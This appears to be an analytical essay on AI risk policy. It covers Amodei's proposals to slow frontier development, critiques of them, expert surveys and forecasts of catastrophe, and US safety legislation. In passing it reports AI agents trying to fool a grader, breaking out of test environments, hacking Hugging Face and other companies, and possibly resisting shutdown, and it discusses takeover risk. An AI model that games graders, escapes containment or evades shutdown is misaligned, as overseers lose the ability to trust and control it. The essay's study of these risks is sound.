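In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown that he would have opposed in 2023. He argues that nobody then knew how to use the extra time. The models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and learn from. He thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

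There is a good argument that laboratory research needs more capable models to study, but risk management includes other work. Between 2023 and 2026, governments could have used extra time to hire experts, write laws and help hospitals secure their computers, none of which required a more capable model. Similarly, NIST began replacing vulnerable cryptography long before anyone had a quantum computer that could break it.

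Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work and that the White House had endorsed similar steps for the whole industry.

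The second essay, published in November, also set out principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. This would give people time to test and understand each model before it is used to build another. Anthropic said it would try a voluntary 14-day version. It also postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by six weeks.

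Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but not that careful ones can necessarily make it acceptable. Careful work does little to help if nobody yet knows what would make a far more capable system safe.

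### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose guesses Gan used, published numerical estimates of the effects of Amodei's proposals a day after his second essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than the postponement because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

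The waiting periods do more, because they slow the process by which each model helps to improve the next:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. For the longer period, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay is less than half the 12 months in Gan's learn-then-replay policy, during which the developer also had to put all its compute into safety research.

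Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so they think a slowdown of that length requires an international agreement. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and raced ahead, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

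The two sides disagree less about the value of an extra year than they seem to. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland could accept that and still deny that the risk would become very small, since a fall from 40 percent to 10 percent, for example, would be a great reduction but leave an enormous danger. They differ mainly on how hard alignment is, and both Amodei's "year or two" and Lifland's "many years" are judgements rather than measurements.

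Amodei and Lifland also differ on what to limit. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects endless disputes over its use, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. His group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model behaves deceptively, although a cap would also slow harmless work.

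### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry design its own supervision. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since the company was preparing to go public and leading the race it wanted to slow. A company in that position can gain from rules that resemble what it already does.

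Karpf has particular doubts about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors, and the government can punish a bank that misleads them. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

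METR's first investigation at Anthropic gives some reason to be less pessimistic. METR took no payment, published an estimate that Anthropic's public statement had obscured, and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed. But one good report does not remove the pressure that Karpf describes, and Anthropic could still decline requests or end the arrangement. Amodei's November proposals would address part of the criticism by making embedded evaluators compulsory for every frontier developer. They do not address the criticism about pay, and they require a government able to enforce them.

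### How fast governments can adapt

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. The European Union's AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to law, from April 2021 to August 2024, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during that time. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would grow about 360-fold while lawmakers spent another 40 months on a similar act.

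Governments also need people who understand AI systems. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, while the US government caps most civil servants' pay at about half that. Another obstacle is the decades of accumulated procedures and veto points that Kapoor and Narayanan blame for the federal government's difficulty in carrying out policies that cross several agencies. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, shows that a government can build technical expertise quickly if it makes this a priority, but testing models is easier to organise than protecting every hospital.

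Fragmented rules cause further delay, though they also have advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor count about 700 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2024, and a company may face different definitions and deadlines in each state. But states can act while Congress is deadlocked, and having several regulators worked reasonably well for self-driving cars. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. Neither thinks that complying with such a law should by itself protect a company from liability for harm.

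Kapoor and Narayanan note that a president can move faster by using emergency powers, but that this bypasses the debate that gives restrictions their legitimacy. They worry that governments that neglect resilience now will resort to such measures later, in a crisis, with greater downsides and less effect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that institutions will have to respond nimbly to effects nobody can foresee.

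A legislature can keep regulation nimble by passing a law once and letting an agency adjust its details. For example, a qualified agency could substantially lengthen Amodei's waiting period as evidence came in. The agency would still need staff who could tell when 90 days was too short.

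## What AI experts say about the risk

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past cases and ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts responded between September and November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before any model defeated the Zero Energy network.

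### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused by misunderstandings, and anonymity means nobody has to defer to a famous expert. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, a month apart, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 took part. About 109 other participants came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. Nearly half of the experts worked at universities, while 12 worked in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for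 a survey about AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

The risks ranged from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm that is hard to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

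The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
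| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Five stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

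The experts thought that users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for acting. They agreed less about which risks were most worrying. When asked to name their top three, only 27 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

### What the percentages mean

The 21.5 percent chance of "catastrophe" includes outcomes that would kill far fewer than a million people. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, and an AI accident that caused the same damage and deaths would reach the top of the scale. For infrastructure, the scale lists "multiple countries without power" as an example of a catastrophe. Spain and Portugal both lost power for much of a day in April 2025, but few people would call that blackout a catastrophe.

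Financial losses can also accumulate slowly. Victims reported almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts expected reported losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. On that path, the total since the start of 2026 would pass $100 billion during 2029, although AI would be responsible for only part of it. An expert who added up losses like this could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

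The method may have raised the numbers too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk would be might spread the 100 points evenly, giving each of the five severity levels 20 percent, which is close to the average chance of catastrophe for dangerous capabilities. The experts didn't simply split their points evenly, since their average severity for that risk was 3.5 out of 5 and an even split would give 3. But people who see five boxes tend to put something in each, which could explain why even exposure to toxic content still had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe after mitigations. One of the experts who rated it wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years.

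All these figures are averages of what people believe, and a few very worried people can pull an average up. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 90 percent, the average is almost 10 percent, although nine of the ten think the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about what share of points belongs at the catastrophic end.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability of the 18 risks, and they warn against inferring a high one. The categories overlap, so an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The same conditions, such as a reckless race between developers, could also cause several of the harms. If the risks were instead independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. At the other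 extreme, if one event caused all of them, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent.

Neither scenario is a forecast. OpenAI has rebuilt its containment since the survey, a change that the business-as-usual scenario excludes. The description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law. The comparison still shows that, on average, the experts thought pragmatic mitigations would roughly halve the largest risks but leave a good deal of danger.

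Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths, but much less obvious for a loss of $100 billion, since rich countries have recovered from storms that cost that much.

### Forecasts of extinction and mass death

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

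Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the lower figure, which comes from a question that assumed AI would one day outperform people at every task. The researchers answered three years ago, before AI agents could do much.

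From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave participants months to consider questions that a survey respondent may answer in a minute. About half of the 169 people who took part were experts in various risks, and half were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, mostly over short periods. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

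The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and in May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophic risk. It used the tournament's definition, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

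| Median forecast that AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The numbers for 2030 are far lower than the Delphi study's, mainly because their threshold is a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. But the threshold can't explain the whole difference. The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 percent by 2031, for AI risks of every kind. That is less than the Delphi experts gave to dangerous capabilities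 alone, even though the threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower and the threshold for financial damage is the same. The Delphi scale also counted harms to privacy and democracy, which probably explains some of the difference. The rest may come from differences between the respondents.

The slow and rapid scenarios are the closest these panels have come to quantifying the gap argument. For the median expert, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe the harm would become, since some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before hundreds of millions of people died.

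Many people on the panel expect both great benefits and serious danger from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of the experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Forecasters who consider the danger small may still want to reduce it. In 2022, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but when the institute asked how they would spend an additional $10,000 on preventing such disasters, they gave AI the largest share.

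### Why the answers differ

Support for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, depends heavily on who is asked. In a July 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled attendees at a public Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent agreed with the statement. Opinion may have shifted over those three years, but the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they were not a random sample.

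The same audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Kestin and Soares had also changed the question, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. After an hour of talk, debate and questions, the average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Among people who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, so the study also partly measures his persuasiveness.

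AI experts are not necessarily experts on AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading AI conference, and received 111 replies. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals are. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of the term as 21 percent, which does not fit these answers.) The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

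Field infers that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That would help if people are unconcerned because they know little about AI safety, but it may be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, who were both well informed and very concerned, also came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people knew about the arguments and how high they rated the risk before the talk.

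Field's respondents also show that experts can coherently be both concerned and sceptical about catastrophic risks. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk reached little agreement after months of structured debate. The concerned group, all experts in the field, predicted a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12 percent.

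In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where they disagreed. On existential risk, 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, and 26 percent were about what will happen. Only 19 percent were about present facts, and 11 percent were about values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and people do not always state their real reasons, but the result agrees with what the adversarial collaboration found by bringing people together.

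The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is exaggerated, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Most of their other differences follow from the disagreement about speed.

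The surveys can give the gap argument only limited support. If an expert gives a high probability of catastrophe because they expect safety measures to fall behind, their estimate already depends on the argument's premises. Citing it as further evidence for those premises counts the same belief twice. The estimate is more useful to people who can't assess the premises themselves and have to decide how far to trust those who can.

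### What named experts and insiders say

People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind "p(doom)". Growiec and Prettner write that it usually means the probability of human extinction this century, but people often use it for other outcomes. Yampolskiy's is 99 percent, and LeCun's is effectively zero. Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20 percent probability AI would turn out "catastrophic". Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. A disaster could meet Amodei's description without killing everyone, so he might not disagree with someone who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction.

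Some of the most recent statements don't include a probability. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to cheat the grading. OpenAI's agents did spend days in July trying to fool a grader, which gives some support to his concern about cheating, but there is much less support for the claim that such cheating would lead to a takeover. "High" is vague, since people might use it for either a 10 percent or a 70 percent chance of something this terrible.

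Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Hinton and Christiano have thought about the problem for years and have far more expertise than most survey respondents. But journalists and organisers invite well-known people partly because their views are striking, so quotations are weak evidence of how common those views are.

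Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These employees have seen how unreleased models behave in tests, so they may have knowledge that outside experts lack and that none of the surveys captures. But "many" could be a small fraction of thousands of employees, and someone can doubt that a model is safe to release without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

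LeCun explained his scepticism about the risk in a 2024 podcast interview, which Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. The July incident gives his view some support, because Hugging Face defended itself with AI models that anyone could download. Yampolskiy answers that past countermeasures worked because people survived the first attack and could learn from it.

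Narayanan and Kapoor make what is probably the most developed sceptical argument, that slow adoption of AI will give people time to respond. Like LeCun's, their argument is about the gap between capabilities and risk management, and it does not depend on catastrophe being impossible.

### How well experts have predicted AI

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. Participants had predicted how well language models would do on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that progress on all three was faster than they had expected. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent, and the superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 percent. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk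 Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025, which covered AI and other topics.

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecast for several benchmarks with the results. For a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The largest error was in hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is one of the capabilities that developers and governments most need warning about.

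Longer-range forecasts have changed quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest tasks AI models would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours long. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

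In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd, who had been more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

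Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have, to some extent, underestimated the danger as well. Suppose a forecaster accepts the panel's median risk estimates for 2100, which are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and ignores the scenarios in between. If the forecaster gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, the overall risk is 3.6 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent increases the risk to 8.4 percent. This is a serious increase, but it is far too small to explain the 170-fold disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. The sceptics there must also have had very different views about what powerful AI would do.

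Predicting AI progress mostly means extending a trend, and forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on many other things, including how people respond to early accidents, whether attackers can do the physical work, and whether AI agents can survive an attempt to shut them down. A researcher can be excellent at estimating next year's benchmark scores but have no special knowledge of epidemics or power grids. Superforecasters have a proven record on politics and economics, but mostly on near-term, familiar events.

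For outcomes many decades away, the tournament rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would forecast. The best guessers gave lower estimates of the danger. Among the AI experts, the top five gave a median probability of 3 percent that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100, compared with 12 percent for the whole group. If people who are good at this kind of guessing also have better judgement in general, their lower estimates support the sceptics. But the superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, possibly because they know one another.

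Waiting will not quickly settle how large the risk is. If one person gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance over five years and another gives it 0.1 percent, both think it probably won't happen. Five years without a catastrophe are only about 1.1 times as likely if the second person is right, so they should barely change anyone's mind.

The Delphi study allows a stronger test because it covers so many risks. If 18 of them each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, one would expect about two catastrophes by then. If the risks were also independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 15 percent. If none occurred, it would still be hard to tell whether the experts had been too worried or people had acted on their warnings, because the estimates assumed that nobody would add safeguards, and companies and governments have already added some.

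## How expert concern is used to justify policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI years before anyone will know how good the experts' estimates are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this an evidence dilemma, because clear evidence may come too late to act on. Amodei mentions an older version of the idea, the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until they are also hard to manage.

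Policymakers who can't wait for evidence have to rely on somebody's judgement of how likely the danger is. The costs of being wrong determine how accurate that judgement must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of AI model might do $1,000 billion of damage in its first year, after which a cheap safeguard will exist. Banning the model for that year would prevent the damage but cost $10 billion in lost business.

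| Cost | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the model for a year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait | $1,000 billion | nothing |

The ban costs $10 billion either way, while the average cost of waiting is $1,000 billion times the probability that the danger is real. The ban is therefore cheaper on average if that probability is above 1 percent, and a government would not need to know whether it is 5 percent or 50. But the threshold moves a long way if the details change:

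| Change to the example | The ban is cheaper if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The ban prevents only half the damage | 2% |
| If the danger is real, there is a 90 percent chance of a clear warning in time to impose the ban | 9% |
| Nobody can repeal the ban, which costs $10 billion a year for 20 years | 20% |

A government that can count on an early warning can sensibly wait unless it is already fairly worried. The evidence dilemma is serious when the warning would come too late, or when people would fail to act on it, as happened with OpenAI's staff in June 2026. The last row shows why it matters whether a government can reverse a policy. Waiting can also have irreversible results, since nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them.

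Amodei's position has followed this logic. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee risks from biological weapons and misbehaving AI, but not the exact form they would take. A law drafted then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which are fairly cheap and produce evidence for later laws. In June 2026 he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

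A government can also decide in advance what would make it act. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. This postpones the disruption of a pause until the danger looks real, but somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable, and agreement on the principle can hide disagreement about the threshold. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but each expert was free to decide how dangerous that was.

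### Putting AI on the agenda

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI made politicians pay attention to a danger that many had regarded as science fiction. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament and called for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. The statement was useful for justifying policy because it gave no probability and proposed no policy of its own, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

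For the same reason, the statement is weak support for anything more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses it to help show a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. But the statement doesn't mention misalignment, so someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to engineer a pandemic could have signed it.

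Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 open letter, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This reverses the usual burden of proof, because governments would ban superintelligence without waiting for experts to agree that it is dangerous, and could not lift the ban until experts agreed that it is safe. Given how widely experts disagree, the ban could last for decades.

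### Claiming a consensus

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Its statement that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is easy to cite as a consensus, but members could accept it whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two. The statement is good evidence that a broad group of scientists takes the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that they agree on how likely it is.

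Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change define "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent, which helps readers tell what the scientists agreed on. A similar scale for AI would make an expert consensus more informative, but might also make it harder to reach.

A politician who cites the AI panel in support of a slowdown also needs further reasons for it, because the panel recommended no policy.

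### Turning judgement into a numerical limit

The AI Futures Project would give expert judgement a much larger role by making experts' estimates part of the law. It proposes limiting the existential risk from each company to, for example, 1 percent per month. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as the company's employees. Each would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would decide whether the company was within the limit.

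The group based the limit on what it thought the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, not on how much risk people should accept. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent the group thought regulation could achieve. But the regulation is meant to slow development, and if the dangerous period lasted 30 months instead, the same monthly average would allow a total risk of 59 percent. A monthly limit therefore has to become stricter as the period gets longer, or come with a limit on the total.

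Compliance could also depend on how much weight the government gives each assessor. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 2.5 percent. The unweighted average is just under 1.1 percent, so the company has to cut its risk. If the government gives the most worried assessor half as much weight as the others, the average drops to about 0.8 percent and the company doesn't have to. Nobody could use past catastrophes to show which weighting was right.

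The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and it warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. It also finds it hard to define when an AI takeover has happened. The definition could be as early as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as late as when more than a billion people have died. The group still considers a well-run risk limit the best kind of regulation, because it would reward a company for anything that reduces the danger, such as using algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient.

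*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) also proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation, but AI systems would make them. These systems would read developers' code and research notes and estimate the probability of particular events, such as a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months of a model's release. An advantage of short-range forecasts is that people could check many of them if they also covered smaller, more common events. The difficulty is that the forecasters would be built on frontier models, and the regulation exists because people don't know how far to trust those models.

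### Arguing for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They made a version of the gap argument, warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

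*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) accurately says that the workers asked for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Preparing such tools is far less disruptive than using them, so even a low probability of danger is enough to justify it. The workers' warning therefore supports their request much more strongly than it would support an immediate pause.

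Mowshowitz thinks the signatories were right to be vague about extinction, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer of them. Nate Soares, quoted in the same post, thinks they softened the message too much. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20 percent or a 90 percent chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed in this way about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once. He leaves out the many experts who put the chance below 2 percent, and closing a bridge causes little disruption if there is another one nearby. But his comparison is a fair criticism of the view that disagreement among experts is a reason to do nothing.

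Scher and colleagues ask for far more than tools. They propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek's R1 model. Training with more than 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

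The paper proposing the treaty argues that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that such a chance is "unacceptable". However, it rejects milder measures such as licensing because of its own view that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Someone who accepted the 10 percent figure but thought alignment was making good progress might prefer licensing. The case for the treaty therefore depends more on the paper's assessment of alignment than on the survey figures.

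### What lawmakers cite

Lawmakers have relied on expert warnings too, but in a different way. These are the main American measures and the reasons their supporters have given:

| Measure | What it does | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (law since 2025) | Makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Concern about catastrophic misuse and malfunction, and recommendations from a group of experts |
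| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Adds independent audits and emergency orders to suspend models | The need to act before another major incident |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties | Agents that hacked companies, and warnings from experts |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill, December 2026) | Sets rules for overseeing the most advanced AI development | Warnings from experts and executives, loss of control of agents, and past failure to regulate social media |

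Supporters of these measures cite incidents and expert concern rather than percentages. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cites a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Co-sponsor Celeste Maloy asks only that companies show they have done the necessary preparation, an argument that would justify regulating almost any powerful product.

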